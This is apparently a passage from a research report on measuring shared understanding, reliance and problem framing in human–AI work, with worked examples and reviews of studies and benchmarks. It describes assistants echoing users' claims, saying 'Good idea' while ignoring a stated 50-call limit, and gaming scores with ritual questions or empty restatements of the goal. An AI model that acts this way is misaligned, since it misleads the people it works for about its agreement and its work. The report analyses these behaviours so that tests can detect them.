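A *mental model* is a person's understanding of how something works, which they use to explain what it is doing and predict what it will do next. Members of a team have a *shared mental model* to the extent that their models match. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork* (DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus, 2010) traces the idea to observations of expert teams, which often coordinate without needing to talk.

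To measure the match, researchers list the main concepts in a task and ask each member how closely each pair of concepts is related. Suppose an employee and an assistant preparing the report on unpaid rent rate the pairs among four concepts from 1 (unrelated) to 5 (closely related). A finance officer who knows the accounting rules rates the same pairs.

| Pair of concepts | Employee | Assistant | Finance officer |
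|---|---|---|---|
| Total owed – former tenants | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total owed – repayment plans | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Total owed – board's target | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Former tenants – repayment plans | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Former tenants – board's target | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Repayment plans – board's target | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A simple similarity score adds up the differences between two columns and divides by the largest possible sum, which is 4 points for each of 6 pairs:

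Similarity = 1 − Σ|a − b| / 24

The employee and the assistant differ by 3 points in total, so their similarity is 1 − 3/24, or 0.88. The employee differs from the finance officer by 9 points, which gives 0.63, and the assistant differs by 10, which gives 0.58. Team researchers call the match between members *similarity* and the match with a correct model *accuracy*. This pair has high similarity and low accuracy because both partners wrongly believe that debts left by former tenants don't count towards the total.

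A score of 0.63 is low, because two people choosing ratings at random would average 0.60. Correlations show the contrast more clearly, at 0.91 between the employee's and the assistant's ratings and 0.05 between the employee's and the finance officer's.

Some researchers use a program called Pathfinder to turn each person's ratings into a network of the most important links and measure how much two networks overlap. Others skip the ratings and ask members whether they agree with statements such as "We understand each other." This is quicker, but the employee and the assistant could both strongly agree and still leave the former tenants out of the report.

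### Knowing who knows what

Partners don't need to know the same things if each knows what to ask the other. Daniel Wegner called this *transactive memory*, meaning each member's own knowledge plus a shared awareness of who knows what. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus trace its use in team research to the observation that teams whose members trained together outperformed teams whose members trained separately.

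Kyle Lewis's 2003 questionnaire is the usual measure of transactive memory. It has 15 statements, five on each of three signs: whether members have specialized knowledge, trust one another's knowledge, and work together smoothly.

The statements about trust are the hardest to apply to an AI assistant. Members of a lasting human team have usually had some chance to learn whose knowledge to trust. An assistant can write confidently about the association's policy on writing off debts without having seen it, and an employee who believes the assistant will give the pair a high score. A better test is to list ten facts the task requires, ask the employee which of them the assistant could supply correctly, and then check.

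### Freezing the task to ask questions

*Situation awareness* is knowledge of what is happening now, whereas mental models and transactive memory concern fairly lasting knowledge. To measure it with Mica Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT), a researcher freezes a simulation at an unannounced moment, blanks the displays, and asks the operator what they have perceived, what it means, and what will happen next. The researcher then compares the answers with the simulator's record.

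In a session on the rent report, a researcher could ask which months the current table covers, whether its total is likely to be too high or too low, and what the assistant will produce next. The researcher can find most of the correct answers in the trajectory and files.

Suppose the researcher asks ten questions, and the employee and the assistant each get seven right. One pair might miss the same three questions, while another pair misses different ones and could answer all ten between them. Both pairs average 70%, but the second could avoid more mistakes if each partner realizes when to ask the other. Researchers should report how many questions both partners got right, how many only one did, and how many neither did.

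Freezing a session to question a person interrupts their work and may draw their attention to something they had missed. With an AI, a researcher can copy the session, question the copy and then discard it, leaving the original undisturbed. How useful the copy's answers are depends on what team cognition is.

### Does team cognition predict performance?

DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of human teams. Team cognition correlated with performance at 0.33, or 0.38 after a correction for imprecise measurement. An estimated 80% of true correlations fell between 0.17 and 0.59.

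Motivation and teamwork behaviour, such as coordinating and helping one another, together explained 11.6% of the differences in performance. Adding cognition raised this to 18.4%, so cognition seems to contribute something the other two don't. These figures are correlations, though, and performing well may also help team members understand one another.

The correlation was higher when people rated the team's performance (0.44) than when researchers measured it by objective results (0.31). DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus had predicted this, partly because raters may notice signs of shared understanding and give the team credit for them. Someone grading a session could make the same mistake if the person and the AI sound as though they understand each other.

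Knowledge distributed among team members, as in transactive memory, predicted performance better than knowledge they held in common (0.44 against 0.32). But only four of the 65 studies measured both shared mental models and transactive memory, so this mostly compares different teams doing different tasks. When Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017) updated the analysis in *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, knowledge held in common predicted performance better. This reversal is a good reason to measure both kinds of knowledge when testing human–AI pairs.

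Similarity predicted performance almost as well as accuracy did (0.30 against 0.34). When members of a human team form their views separately and agree, they may well be right, so similarity is partly a sign of accuracy. Similarity may not be a sign of accuracy when an assistant formed its view by reading the employee's messages.

A later meta-analysis, *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), found that team cognition matters most when a team has few other supports, such as helpful technology or leadership. If this also holds for work with AI assistants, shared understanding should matter less for a programming task with thorough automatic tests than for writing a report that nobody can check automatically.

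### Team cognition as interaction

All these methods question individuals and combine their answers. Nancy Cooke and colleagues, whose drone experiments appeared in the previous section, reject that approach in *Interactive team cognition* (2013). They argue that team cognition is an activity rather than something a team has, that researchers should measure it at the team level, and that it can't be separated from its context.

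In the drone simulation, for example, the navigator might know that a waypoint has changed, and the pilot might know that the navigator has this information. Both would do well on a questionnaire, but the team would still miss its target if the navigator sent the change too late. The delay would show up in the roadblock scoring but not in the combined questionnaire scores.

The two views are more compatible than the debate suggests. Knowledge can predict performance, as the meta-analyses found, even if people must interact to use it. For human teams, the choice depends mostly on which method predicts more and takes fewer resources.

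The choice also affects whether data from an AI are meaningful. A language model answers a question about its assumptions by generating more text, and the assumptions in that text may not be the ones that shaped its work. For example, a copy of the assistant that is asked which months the table covers might reread the employee's request and answer "April to March", even though the table the assistant has already built runs from January to December. A model can also produce a full set of relatedness ratings for concepts that had no influence on the report.

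People's accounts of themselves are unreliable too. Developers in METR's study, for example, misjudged how much time AI saved them. But a person who answers a question at least carries the same beliefs into the rest of the session. Researchers need to check an AI's answers against its behaviour, which in this case means opening the table, before they can use those answers as evidence of its mental model.

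Behaviour alone can also be ambiguous. Two partners may exchange few messages because they understand each other well, like the expert teams that inspired research on mental models, or because neither has noticed a problem. It makes sense to question the person, infer the assistant's assumptions from what it does, and record whether information passes between them in time.

### Observable, predictable and directable

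Human-factors researchers have approached the same problem by asking what a machine needs to work as a partner. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) names two properties. A machine is *observable* if people can see what it is doing and what it will do next, and *directable* if they can easily redirect it when they see a need to step in.

*Ten Challenges for Making Automation a "Team Player"* (Klein, Woods and colleagues, 2004) extended the requirements to both partners. As summarized in *Different but Equal* (Pinhanez, Candello and colleagues, 2018), the partners must agree to work together, be able to predict and direct each other, and maintain common ground. The agreement is usually tacit, so partners rely on small signals that the other is still taking part. An assistant breaks the agreement if it drops one of the employee's requirements without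 saying so.

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, put interdependence at the centre of designing such machines, which means starting from what each partner needs from the other. Their later work, from 2014, treats observability, predictability and directability as the three requirements for meeting those needs. Each can become a test item in both directions:

| Property | Testing the assistant | Testing the person |
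|---|---|---|
| Observable | Stop the session and ask the employee which file the assistant is using | Have the employee change a figure and see whether the assistant's next step uses it |
| Predictable | Ask the employee what the assistant will do next | Ask a copy of the assistant which of two drafts the employee will choose |
| Directable | Request a change halfway through and count the turns until it takes effect | Have the assistant flag a doubtful figure and record whether the employee checks it |

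Prediction scores should be corrected for easy guesses. If the assistant responds with a full draft 80% of the time, an employee can be right 80% of the time by always predicting one. An employee who is right 88% of the time has achieved (0.88 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80), or 40%, of the possible improvement over that guess.

Presentation may also affect predictability. Pinhanez and colleagues gave people financial advice either from a single chatbot or from four that appeared to be specialists. The two versions differed only in the name shown beside each message. People reached their goals equally well in both, but some evidence suggested that they could predict the group of four better. Names that indicated which chatbot knew about savings or treasury bonds may have helped them guess which would answer. A predictability score therefore applies to an assistant in a particular interface, and might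 change if a developer put the same model in another product.

An assistant can score well on observability, predictability and directability without being a good partner. It can be observable because it sends more progress notes than people have time to read, and predictable because it answers every request with a complete report. The most directable assistant would follow any instruction at once, including a mistaken one to delete all former tenants from the accounts. A test of directability should therefore include a few mistaken instructions, for which the best response is to raise the problem before acting.

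### Accepting the right answers and rejecting the wrong ones

An employee who can predict when the assistant will be wrong knows when to check its work. *Appropriate reliance* means accepting the assistant's contributions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. *Over-reliance* is accepting wrong contributions, and *under-reliance* is rejecting right ones.

Suppose an employee reviews an AI's answers to 100 questions about tenants' accounts, and the researcher knows which answers are correct:

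| | Employee accepts | Employee rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| AI is wrong | 14 | 6 | 20 |

The over-reliance rate is 14 / 20, or 70%, and the under-reliance rate is 8 / 80, or 10%. A second employee accepts 68 of the right answers and 4 of the wrong ones, which gives an over-reliance rate of 20% and an under-reliance rate of 15%.

The overall acceptance rates, 86% and 72%, don't show which employee relies on the AI more sensibly. Counting appropriate decisions is only slightly better. The first employee makes 78 and the second 84, but someone who accepts everything without looking makes 80, more than the first employee. Subtracting the acceptance rate for wrong answers from the rate for right answers better measures how well people tell the two apart. The first employee accepts 90% of right answers and 70% of wrong ones, a difference of 20 points. The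 difference is 65 points for the second employee and zero for the person who accepts everything.

As AI improves, over-reliance becomes harder to measure because there are fewer wrong answers for people to accept. If only 2 of 100 answers are wrong, the employee's over-reliance rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Inserting errors deliberately would provide more cases.

Acceptance isn't always reliance, either, because the employee might have given the same wrong answer without help. To find out, researchers can ask for the employee's own answer before showing the AI's, then count only the cases in which the two differ. If 5 of the 14 wrong answers the first employee accepted matched their own, they switched to the AI's answer in 9 of the remaining 15 cases, so the over-reliance rate falls to 60%. However, answering first takes effort and may make people more critical than usual.

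An employee can reject the AI's wrong total and replace it with another wrong total, so the final result needs a separate grade.

Questionnaires are an alternative that takes less work. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of measures for competent use of generative AI, describes one that people fill in after a realistic problem-solving task, which distinguishes reflective, cautious, thoughtless and collaborative reliance on AI. The review proposes measuring knowledge, verification and reliance separately, since someone who knows a lot about AI but seldom verifies its output needs different training from someone who knows little. It also describes a critical thinking scale whose scores are linked to people's actual fact-checking. Without such a link, a questionnaire might only record how careful people believe they are.

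### Reliance in a ten-hour task

The two-by-two table works when each answer is right or wrong and the person either accepts or rejects it. In longer work, people paraphrase, combine and partly correct what the AI gives them. Lepine, Weeratunga and colleagues (2025) developed measures for this kind of work in *Evaluations at Work*, using a financial valuation task. They gave freelancers with two to five years' experience in finance or accounting up to ten hours to value a fictitious tyre manufacturer with ChatGPT's help. The analysis covered 34 participants and 1,168 exchanges.

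The researchers divided the valuation into 116 subtasks, arranged as a tree, and had 93 practitioners review it. They then labelled each message with the subtasks it mentioned, and seven experienced graders rated the participants' work on each subtask.

Lepine and colleagues estimated how much of ChatGPT's output ended up in the final report by combining similarity of meaning, shared words and matching numbers into one usage score. Each additional point multiplied the odds of a higher quality rating by 1.34 on average. This multiplier varied between participants: it was 1.04, almost no benefit, for those one standard deviation below the average and 1.73 for those one standard deviation above it.

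The usage score measures how much people took from the AI, but not whether they were right to take it. A wrong number copied into the report counts as much as a right one. If a participant supplied a number and ChatGPT repeated it, the match would also count as use of ChatGPT's content. The association Lepine and colleagues found between use and quality is therefore weaker evidence of appropriate reliance than a low over-reliance rate would have been.

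They also measured how well ChatGPT's replies fitted what the person was asking about and already knew:

- *Unanswered queries* are subtasks the person mentions but the reply doesn't.
- *Unsolicited information* covers subtasks in the reply that the person didn't mention.
- *Intra-turn diversity* is the average distance in the tree between the subtasks mentioned in one exchange.
- The *information frontier* is the set of subtasks the person has paid enough attention to for some of the information to sink in.

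A subtask joins the frontier once it has accumulated 0.25 units of attention. Each message carries one unit, divided equally among the subtasks it mentions. If a message covers two subtasks, each gets 0.5 and joins immediately, but if it covers five, each gets 0.2 and has to come up again before it joins. The threshold is based on research suggesting that people can hold about four chunks of information in short-term memory.

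The odds of a higher quality rating fell by about 23% for each step between a subtask and the frontier. Intra-turn diversity was weakly associated with lower quality at first, but the association was no longer significant in a second analysis that controlled for distance from the frontier. That analysis used 498 observations instead of 920, so the smaller sample may also have contributed to the loss of significance.

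Lepine and colleagues suggest that assistants that volunteer new information may undermine performance. That is possible, but nobody randomly assigned participants to assistants that volunteered more or less information. Subtasks far from what a person knows may be harder whatever the assistant does.

The diversity measure can also be high when there is no misunderstanding. Lepine and colleagues describe high values as a sign of misalignment, but their formula averages the distances among all subtasks in the exchange. If an employee asks about two unrelated subtasks and the assistant addresses only those two, diversity is high even though the assistant did what the employee wanted. The counts of unanswered queries and unsolicited information don't have this problem.

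### Does the assistant remember how the person works?

*MultiSessionCollab* (Mehri, Kargupta et al., 2026) tested how well the assistant modeled the user by counting how often users had to repeat their preferences. Each of 100 simulated users had three preferences, such as short answers with the main points at the end. The users worked through 20 problems from each of five existing tests, starting a new session for each problem.

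The simulated user keeps a draft answer that the assistant can't see. When a reply is helpful and respects the user's preferences, the user updates the draft. When a reply violates a preference, the user states that preference and leaves the draft unchanged. The benchmark calls the number of these reminders "user effort". This report uses that term much more broadly elsewhere, so the table uses "reminders" instead.

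Mehri and colleagues compared assistants with and without memory. After each session, the assistant with memory wrote notes on what it had learned about the user, and it was given those notes at the start of the next session.

| Model | Success without memory | Success with memory | Reminders without | Reminders with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% | 46.4% | 2.98 | 1.96 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% | 45.5% | 3.00 | 2.65 |
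| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% | 35.5% | 2.63 | 2.11 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.2% | 35.2% | 2.67 | 2.62 |

Memory barely helped Qwen until the researchers trained it to write better notes. Its success rate then rose to 39.6%, and its reminders fell to 2.01. For Llama 3.3, most of the improvement came in the first five sessions. All four models are fairly small or old.

The drop in reminders is good evidence that the notes worked. The rise in success is weaker as separate evidence, because the simulated user learns nothing from a reply that violates a preference. An assistant that respects preferences more often must therefore get more chances to improve the draft, even if its explanations are no better. Mehri and colleagues acknowledge that real users can often learn something useful from a reply they dislike. They made the rule strict to isolate the effect of respecting preferences.

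Nineteen people also worked through three sessions with each kind of assistant, using preferences they had adopted for the study. By the third session, the median conversation about coding took 6 turns with memory and 10 without. In sessions that mixed writing, mathematics and coding, the medians were 4 and 8. Participants found the memory less effective in the mixed sessions, and said that stating a preference again still worked better than relying on what the assistant had learned.

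Counting reminders works better with a simulated user than with a real one. The simulated user is supposed to object every time the assistant ignores a preference, although Mehri and colleagues had to leave out coding because the simulated user didn't object reliably there. A real user may get tired of asking for short answers and put up with long ones, which improves the assistant's score. An assistant could also reduce the count by asking about preferences at the start of every session, which takes the user effort but doesn't count as a reminder. And because the preferences never change, the benchmark can't test whether an assistant keeps applying an old one after the user has changed their mind.

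### When the assistant echoes the person

An assistant that reads the employee's ratings before giving its own can achieve perfect similarity by copying them. It can do almost as well by inferring the employee's opinions from earlier messages. In Zeng and colleagues' card game, the AI matchers confirmed whether or not they needed to, which shows that an AI's agreement can be weak evidence of shared understanding. Training on users' approval may encourage more such agreement.

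One way to detect echoing is to copy a session partway through and have the employee make opposite claims in the two copies. In one, the employee writes that former tenants' debts count towards the total, and in the other that they don't. Both copies include files containing the accounting rules. If the assistant agrees both times, its agreement isn't evidence that it shares the employee's understanding of the accounts.

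Repeating this with many claims gives a two-by-two table for the assistant's reliance on the person. Suppose the assistant accepts 18 of 20 true claims and 13 of 20 false ones. Its acceptance rates are 90% and 65%. The difference is 25 points, hardly better than the first employee's 20. An assistant that accepted every claim or disputed every claim would have a difference of zero.

Rewarding agreement could even discourage the assistant from correcting the mistake about former tenants. If the assistant had read the rules and raised the subject, its ratings would have matched the employee's less closely. The remark would also have counted as unsolicited information, possibly far from the employee's information frontier. Only a comparison with the finance officer's ratings would show that the assistant was right to bring it up.

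## Measuring how partners define the problem together

The finance officer could settle whether former tenants' debts belong in the total because the accounting rules already covered it. Other sessions begin before anyone knows the right question. Suppose a sales manager at a company that delivers coffee to offices asks an AI assistant for a dashboard of monthly sales by region. The assistant asks whether a sale counts on the day of the order or the day of delivery, and the manager says delivery. The first draft shows flat sales in every region, although the company signed up 300 new customers that year. "Then we must be losing as many as we win," the manager writes, and after that the two try to find out why customers leave.

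The question about delivery dates is *clarification*, because it asks for something the manager already wanted and could have written in the first message. The change from regional sales to lost customers is *problem framing*, which means deciding what the problem is, what counts as a solution and which constraints matter. Asking more questions at the start might not have led to this change, because the manager formed the new goal only after seeing the draft.

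If people write down what they want before a session, as suggested earlier for grading results, a researcher can also use that note to distinguish clarification from framing. An answer that matches the note is clarification. A final goal that contradicts the note or is missing from it may result from framing.

### The joint problem space

*The Construction of Shared Knowledge in Collaborative Problem Solving* (Roschelle and Teasley, 1995) is the usual starting point for studying how two people develop a shared understanding of a problem. In this case study, two 15-year-old boys used a physics simulation in which they adjusted the velocity and acceleration of a particle until it moved like a ball on the same screen. Roschelle and Teasley called what the boys built together a *joint problem space*, which consists of their shared goals, their shared description of the current situation, the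 actions they know they can take, and the links between these.

They traced this space by following how one boy introduced an idea, how the other accepted it, and how the two noticed and repaired differences in what they meant. One sign of a shared problem was a sentence that one partner began and the other finished. If the sales manager said "if most of them leave in the first few months" and a colleague added "then it can't be the annual price rise", the colleague must have understood what the manager was trying to explain. Actions could also be a sign, such as one boy moving the mouse in step with what the other was saying.

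Finishing a partner's sentence is much weaker evidence of a shared understanding of the problem when a language model does it than when a person does, because developers first train such models to continue other people's text. Actions hold up better as evidence. If the assistant's next chart compares customers who left with customers who stayed, the assistant is working on the manager's new problem, whatever it wrote beforehand.

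### Why groups of able students failed

Partners can also fail to use an idea that one of them has already put into words. Brigid Barron studied this in 2003 with groups of three sixth-graders who were all good at mathematics. The students had to plan a trip home from a place called Cedar Creek that would end before nightfall. According to a reader's notes on the study, *Barron (2003)* (2011), Barron analyzed the first subproblem, which required three calculations worth up to two points each. Seven groups solved it completely, one solved it partly, and four got less than half of it right.

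The groups had similar prior achievement, took similar numbers of turns, and made similar numbers of correct proposals. Schmid (2026) explains in *When smart groups fail* that they differed in how partners responded. Barron coded each response to a correct proposal as accepting it, discussing it, or rejecting or ignoring it. Successful groups were much more likely than the others to accept or discuss correct proposals. Students from the successful groups also did better when they later solved the same problem and a related one alone.

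The videos suggest why groups failed to take up good proposals. In one unsuccessful group, two members worked on different parts of the problem while the third mostly wrote things down. The third member made good suggestions, but so hesitantly that a partner talked over them. Successful groups had coordination problems too, but their members insisted on having each other's attention, for instance by asking the others to wait until everyone had written down the first part.

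Barron's study can't show that ignoring proposals caused the failures, because it had only 12 groups and Barron sorted them by their success before comparing their talk. A group that already understands the problem will find it easier to recognize a correct proposal. The proposer may also be partly responsible when a correct proposal is ignored, because Barron found that partners accepted correct proposals more often when they were related to what the group had just been discussing.

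Barron could tell which proposals were correct because the problem had a fixed answer. Whether a coffee company should study regions or lost customers has no fixed answer, so a researcher who uses the coding for problem framing has to include every proposal about what the problem is. It also makes sense to code rejecting a proposal separately from ignoring it. Either response to a correct proposal is a loss, but rejecting a doubtful one for a good reason is part of framing a problem well.

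### When the problem and the solution change together

Design researchers have studied how a problem changes while people work on it. In a model that Mary Lou Maher developed in the 1990s, a designer searches both a *problem space* of possible requirements and a *solution space* of possible designs. The designer judges designs by the current requirements, then uses the most promising design to reconsider the requirements, and repeats this until the design and the requirements fit each other. Maher called this process *co-evolution*.

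*Creativity in the design process* (Dorst and Cross, 2001) compared this model with recordings of nine experienced industrial designers. Each had two and a half hours to design a litter system for a Dutch train while thinking aloud. In the 26th minute, one designer thought of replacing the bins with a hole in the floor, then learned that the train's toilets already emptied onto the rails. The designer was shocked, decided to change that too, and asked to discuss this reading of the assignment with the railway. Five judges gave the resulting design the highest score for creativity and the second-highest overall.

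The designer with the highest overall score also changed the assignment, but mostly by narrowing it. In the 20th minute, this designer noticed that the brief asked for a litter "system", which would include getting the litter off the train. Later, the designer kept the existing method of emptying the bins and gave up on building a bin into the seat because time was short. A score based only on broadening the problem would not have reflected the value of these decisions.

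The designers' own impressions of originality were unreliable. Several information sheets mentioned newspapers, which made up 40% of the litter, and all nine designers thought of collecting newspapers separately and considered the idea original. A researcher who asked people at the end of a session whether they had found a new way to see the problem would therefore learn little about how unusual it was.

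Maher and Tang, in *Co-evolution as a computational and cognitive model of design*, show how to code such changes. They divided a design student's spoken thoughts about an electric kettle into segments, each expressing one intention. They labelled a segment "problem" if it concerned what the kettle should have or do, and "solution" if it concerned the features or behaviour of an actual design. When a segment led to one about the problem, they coded whether the student added a requirement, refined one, searched for new ones, or re-examined those in the brief. While sketching the lid, for example, the student realized that the kettle needed a logo, which Maher and Tang coded as adding a requirement.

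In a second study, an architect designed a house, then described the process while watching a video of it. Of the 539 segments, 121 (22%) concerned the problem, and these occurred throughout the session. If work with an assistant follows the same pattern, testing only for questions at the start will miss much of the framing.

The counts depend heavily on how a researcher divides the record. One remark by the architect about the site, its views and the direction of the sun was one segment when Maher and Tang divided by intention, but four when they also divided by topic. Finer segments give a researcher more chances to count a shift between problem and solution, so studies are comparable only if they divide the record the same way.

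A chat record also contains much less of a person's thinking than these protocols do. The sales manager might think of lost customers during a meeting, then return to the session and ask for a different chart without explaining why. Asking the manager to think aloud or comment on a replay would recover some of the missing reasons, though both take extra time.

### Coding the coffee session

In the rest of the coffee session, the assistant finds that most customers who leave do so within three months, and suggests concentrating on them. The manager agrees. The assistant then proposes a model that predicts who will leave. The manager replies that a prediction is no use without the reason, and suggests phoning former customers, but no more than 50 because the team is busy. The assistant writes "Good idea" but returns a list of 180 people to call.

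| Proposal about the problem | Made by | Partner's response |
|---|---|---|
| Explain why customers leave instead of comparing regions | Manager | Accepted |
| Concentrate on the first three months | Assistant | Accepted |
| Predict who will leave next | Assistant | Rejected with a reason |
| Phone no more than 50 former customers | Manager | Ignored |

*Uptake of proposals* is the share of proposals that the partner accepts or discusses. The manager took up both of the assistant's proposals, counting the reasoned rejection as discussion, and the assistant took up one of the manager's two. The last row has to be coded from what the assistant did, because a rater going by its words alone would have recorded an acceptance.

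The *number of distinct framings* is three: comparing regions, explaining losses and predicting losses. Two framings are distinct if solving one problem could leave the other unsolved. Focusing on the first three months narrows the second framing, so it doesn't count as a fourth.

For each constraint, the researcher records who introduced it and who decided on it. The manager chose between order and delivery dates after the assistant raised the question, but set the limit of 50 calls alone. This record can reveal an imbalance that uptake hides. *Collaborative Problem-solution Co-evolution in Creative Design* reports that in human design teams, the leader often started the episodes in which problem and solution changed together. An assistant that writes most of the text has many more chances to define the problem than the person managing it, so that person may not lead in the way a team leader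 does.

In this example, the answer to *when and why the goal changed* is that it changed after the first draft, because flat sales didn't fit with 300 new customers. The manager drew that conclusion from the assistant's chart, so crediting only one of them would be misleading.

Finally, *experts rate the problem statement*. They read the original request and the final version in random order, along with the facts available to the pair, and judge how much solving each problem would help the company. The procedure can follow Dorst and Cross, whose five judges scored the designs independently. Their overall scores had an alpha of 0.71, a reasonable level of agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect. But those judges rated finished designs, and agreement on problem statements might be lower. Experts should give their ratings before anyone knows how the project turned out, because knowing that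 a project succeeded, even by luck, can lead them to rate its problem statement too highly.

Uptake needs the most care when one partner is an AI. In Barron's groups, somebody had to speak up to make a proposal, and each proposal took up part of a limited conversation. An assistant can effortlessly put ten proposals in one message, and a busy person may sensibly respond to only one. The person's uptake would then be 10%, which would suggest a serious problem in a group of schoolchildren. Researchers could count only the proposals that a partner asks the other to decide on, or report uptake alongside the number of proposals per message.

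### How often assistants ask

Most evidence about AI assistants concerns smaller conversational moves than these. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) studied three *grounding acts*, which are moves people use to establish common ground. A clarification checks what the other person meant, a follow-up question asks for more information about it, and an acknowledgement signals understanding. A question is probably a clarification rather than a follow-up if putting "OK" before it sounds awkward.

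The researchers took 300 recorded conversations in which an expert (a teacher, a persuader or someone offering emotional support) talked with another person. At each of the expert's turns, they gave GPT-3.5 the conversation so far and had it write the next message. The model's messages were on average 77.5% less likely to contain a grounding act than the expert's. The conversation always continued from the expert's original message, not the model's, so the experiment couldn't test whether the model's messages caused misunderstandings.

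The paper measures placement as well as frequency by treating the human and the model as two raters and calculating kappa for where they used each act. In the emotional support conversations, human supporters asked follow-up questions in 28% of their messages and GPT-3.5 in 11%. A prompt designed to reduce the gap raised the model's rate to 42%, but kappa only rose from 0.12 to 0.26. The model still often asked questions at different moments than people did. People also differ from one another in when they ask, so a kappa of 1 would be an unreasonable target.

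*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analyzed logs of real conversations with ChatGPT and Bing Chat. Users clarified in 6% of their messages and assistants in 2% of theirs. Users asked roughly 16 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants did, compared with 1.7 times as many when a person played the assistant. The AI assistants gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, while people playing the assistant did so in 5%.

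Trouble also tended to continue from one message to the next. In the ChatGPT logs, 12% of users' first messages corrected, restated or restarted something. When the first message did so, the next one did too 30% of the time. Early misunderstandings may cause later ones, as the paper suggests, but some requests are harder to explain and would cause trouble at every turn.

The same paper introduces RIFTS, a test of whether an assistant asks questions when it should and otherwise just answers. It contains 1,740 opening requests from real conversations. The researchers trained a model to predict, from the request alone, how the user would continue, and kept the requests for which the prediction was confident and correct. The assistant should ask a clarifying question if the user went on to correct or clarify something, ask a follow-up question if the user built on the answer, and just answer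 if the user did neither.

Models released up to early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They were right 96% of the time when no question was needed but only 2% of the time when one was. These results are too old to describe current assistants, but penalizing unnecessary questions is worth keeping because it prevents an assistant that asks about everything from getting a high score.

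It is less certain when a clarifying question is necessary. RIFTS labels the request "What causes tailbone pain?" as needing one, but many people would prefer a short list of common causes, followed by an offer to narrow it down. The labels also reflect how users responded to older models, whose answers may have created the need to clarify. A small model's score rose to 54% with a second forecaster signaling when to ask, but the same method produced that forecaster and chose the test items, so its advice was probably unusually well suited to them.

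Neither type of question corresponds to framing. "Which regions do you want?" and "What decision will the dashboard help you make?" can both count as clarifying questions, but only the second prompts the manager to reconsider the dashboard. RIFTS also stops after the assistant's first reply, so it would miss the change of goal that comes much later in the coffee session.

### Recording branches and reversals

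*Alignment-Process-Outcome* (Li, Zhu and Narechania, 2026) proposes recording the whole collaboration as a path across a disc, from the problem at the centre to a finished solution somewhere on the edge. Distance from the centre represents progress, and direction represents the kind of solution the partners are heading for. The path can advance, branch, or backtrack. A researcher could count the branches and reversals to see whether a pair explored alternatives or went straight to the first plausible answer.

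Li and colleagues derived the framework by reasoning about collaboration rather than analyzing recorded sessions. They argue persuasively that systems shouldn't treat backtracking as failure, because this would discourage exploration. They also warn against judging partners' intentions by semantic similarity alone. "I support Plan A" and "I oppose Plan A" are similar as text, so a program that measured uptake by similarity could record an objection as agreement.

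But the disc has a fixed centre. The proposal assumes that collaboration often starts from a well-defined problem, so it records changes to the solution better than changes to the problem. When the sales manager turned to lost customers, the unfinished dashboard would look like lost progress, even though the draft had helped the manager find a better question. One remedy is to start a new disc whenever the goal changes and note which work carries over.

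### Do AI suggestions narrow the search?

An assistant that proposes ideas early could also reduce the number of alternatives a person considers. Psychologists call sticking to an early example *fixation*. *The Effects of Generative AI on Design Fixation and Divergent Thinking* (Wadinambiarachchi, Kelly and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on fixation with 60 people. Participants who had an AI image generator stayed closer to an initial example than those who worked unaided. The participants with the generator also produced fewer, less varied and less original ideas.

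The range of framings can narrow across sessions even when each session seems to go well. In an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024), readers rated short stories as more creative when the writers could get ideas from an AI, but those stories were also more alike. Similarly, 20 sales managers using the same assistant might all consider the same three framings, whereas 20 managers who each thought of three independently might come up with a dozen between them. Counting framings per session would give both groups the same score because each manager considers three.

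These experiments used pictures and stories, so they are only indirect evidence about business problems. People also converge without AI, as the nine designers did with their newspapers. Researchers could isolate the assistant's influence by giving everyone the same background information, asking some people to write down possible framings before seeing the assistant's suggestions and others afterwards, and comparing how many distinct framings each group produced.

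### A hidden specification can't reward a better problem

Many tests of collaboration begin with a complete specification. The test designer hides part of it from the assistant, gives that part to a simulated user, and checks at the end whether the result meets the full specification. This is a sensible way to score clarification, because an assistant that asks about the missing part will do better than one that guesses wrong.

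The same test can't measure framing, because its designer has already decided what the problem is. Suppose the specification describes a dashboard of regional sales. An assistant that points out a loss of customers gets no credit for it, and if the simulated user agrees to work on that instead, the final result fails the test. In the test by Tack and colleagues, the user's request keeps changing, but the designers still decide the final problem in advance, so the assistant only has to follow the changes. PISA's collaborative problem-solving test for pupils has a similar limit, since its designers also choose the problems.

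A better test could borrow from Dorst and Cross, who gave designers information sheets only on request. The sheets supposedly came from different sources and were somewhat vague and inconsistent. For the coffee company, one sheet might list sales, another new contracts, and a third complaints from drivers. A real person would work through them with an assistant, and experts would rate the problem the two settled on. This costs much more than running a script, and the experts may disagree.

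The experts should be free to prefer a problem that the test's designers never thought of. Planting one insight for the pair to find would be easier, but it would turn lost customers into another hidden answer, and an assistant could then learn to suggest customer loss whenever it sees flat sales.

### Ritual questions and convenient problems

Rewarding assistants for asking questions, based on Imai and colleagues' finding about early questions, may lead them to ask questions whose answers they don't need. Copying the session, as in the test for echoing, and changing the answer in one copy can reveal such questions. If the manager answers "orders" in one copy and "deliveries" in the other, and both dashboards come out the same, the question served no purpose.

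Restating the goal is just as easy to fake. Shaikh and colleagues (2025) found that assistants acknowledged requests more often than people did, which they say gives a false sense of understanding. An assistant could begin every reply with "So your goal is to understand why customers leave" and still send 180 names. The restatement deserves credit only if it reveals a difference that the partners then settle, or if the later work respects it. Similarly, an assistant could raise its count of framings by listing five in its first message. Counting a framing only after someone has explored it or given a reason to drop it would remove most of the benefit of doing this.

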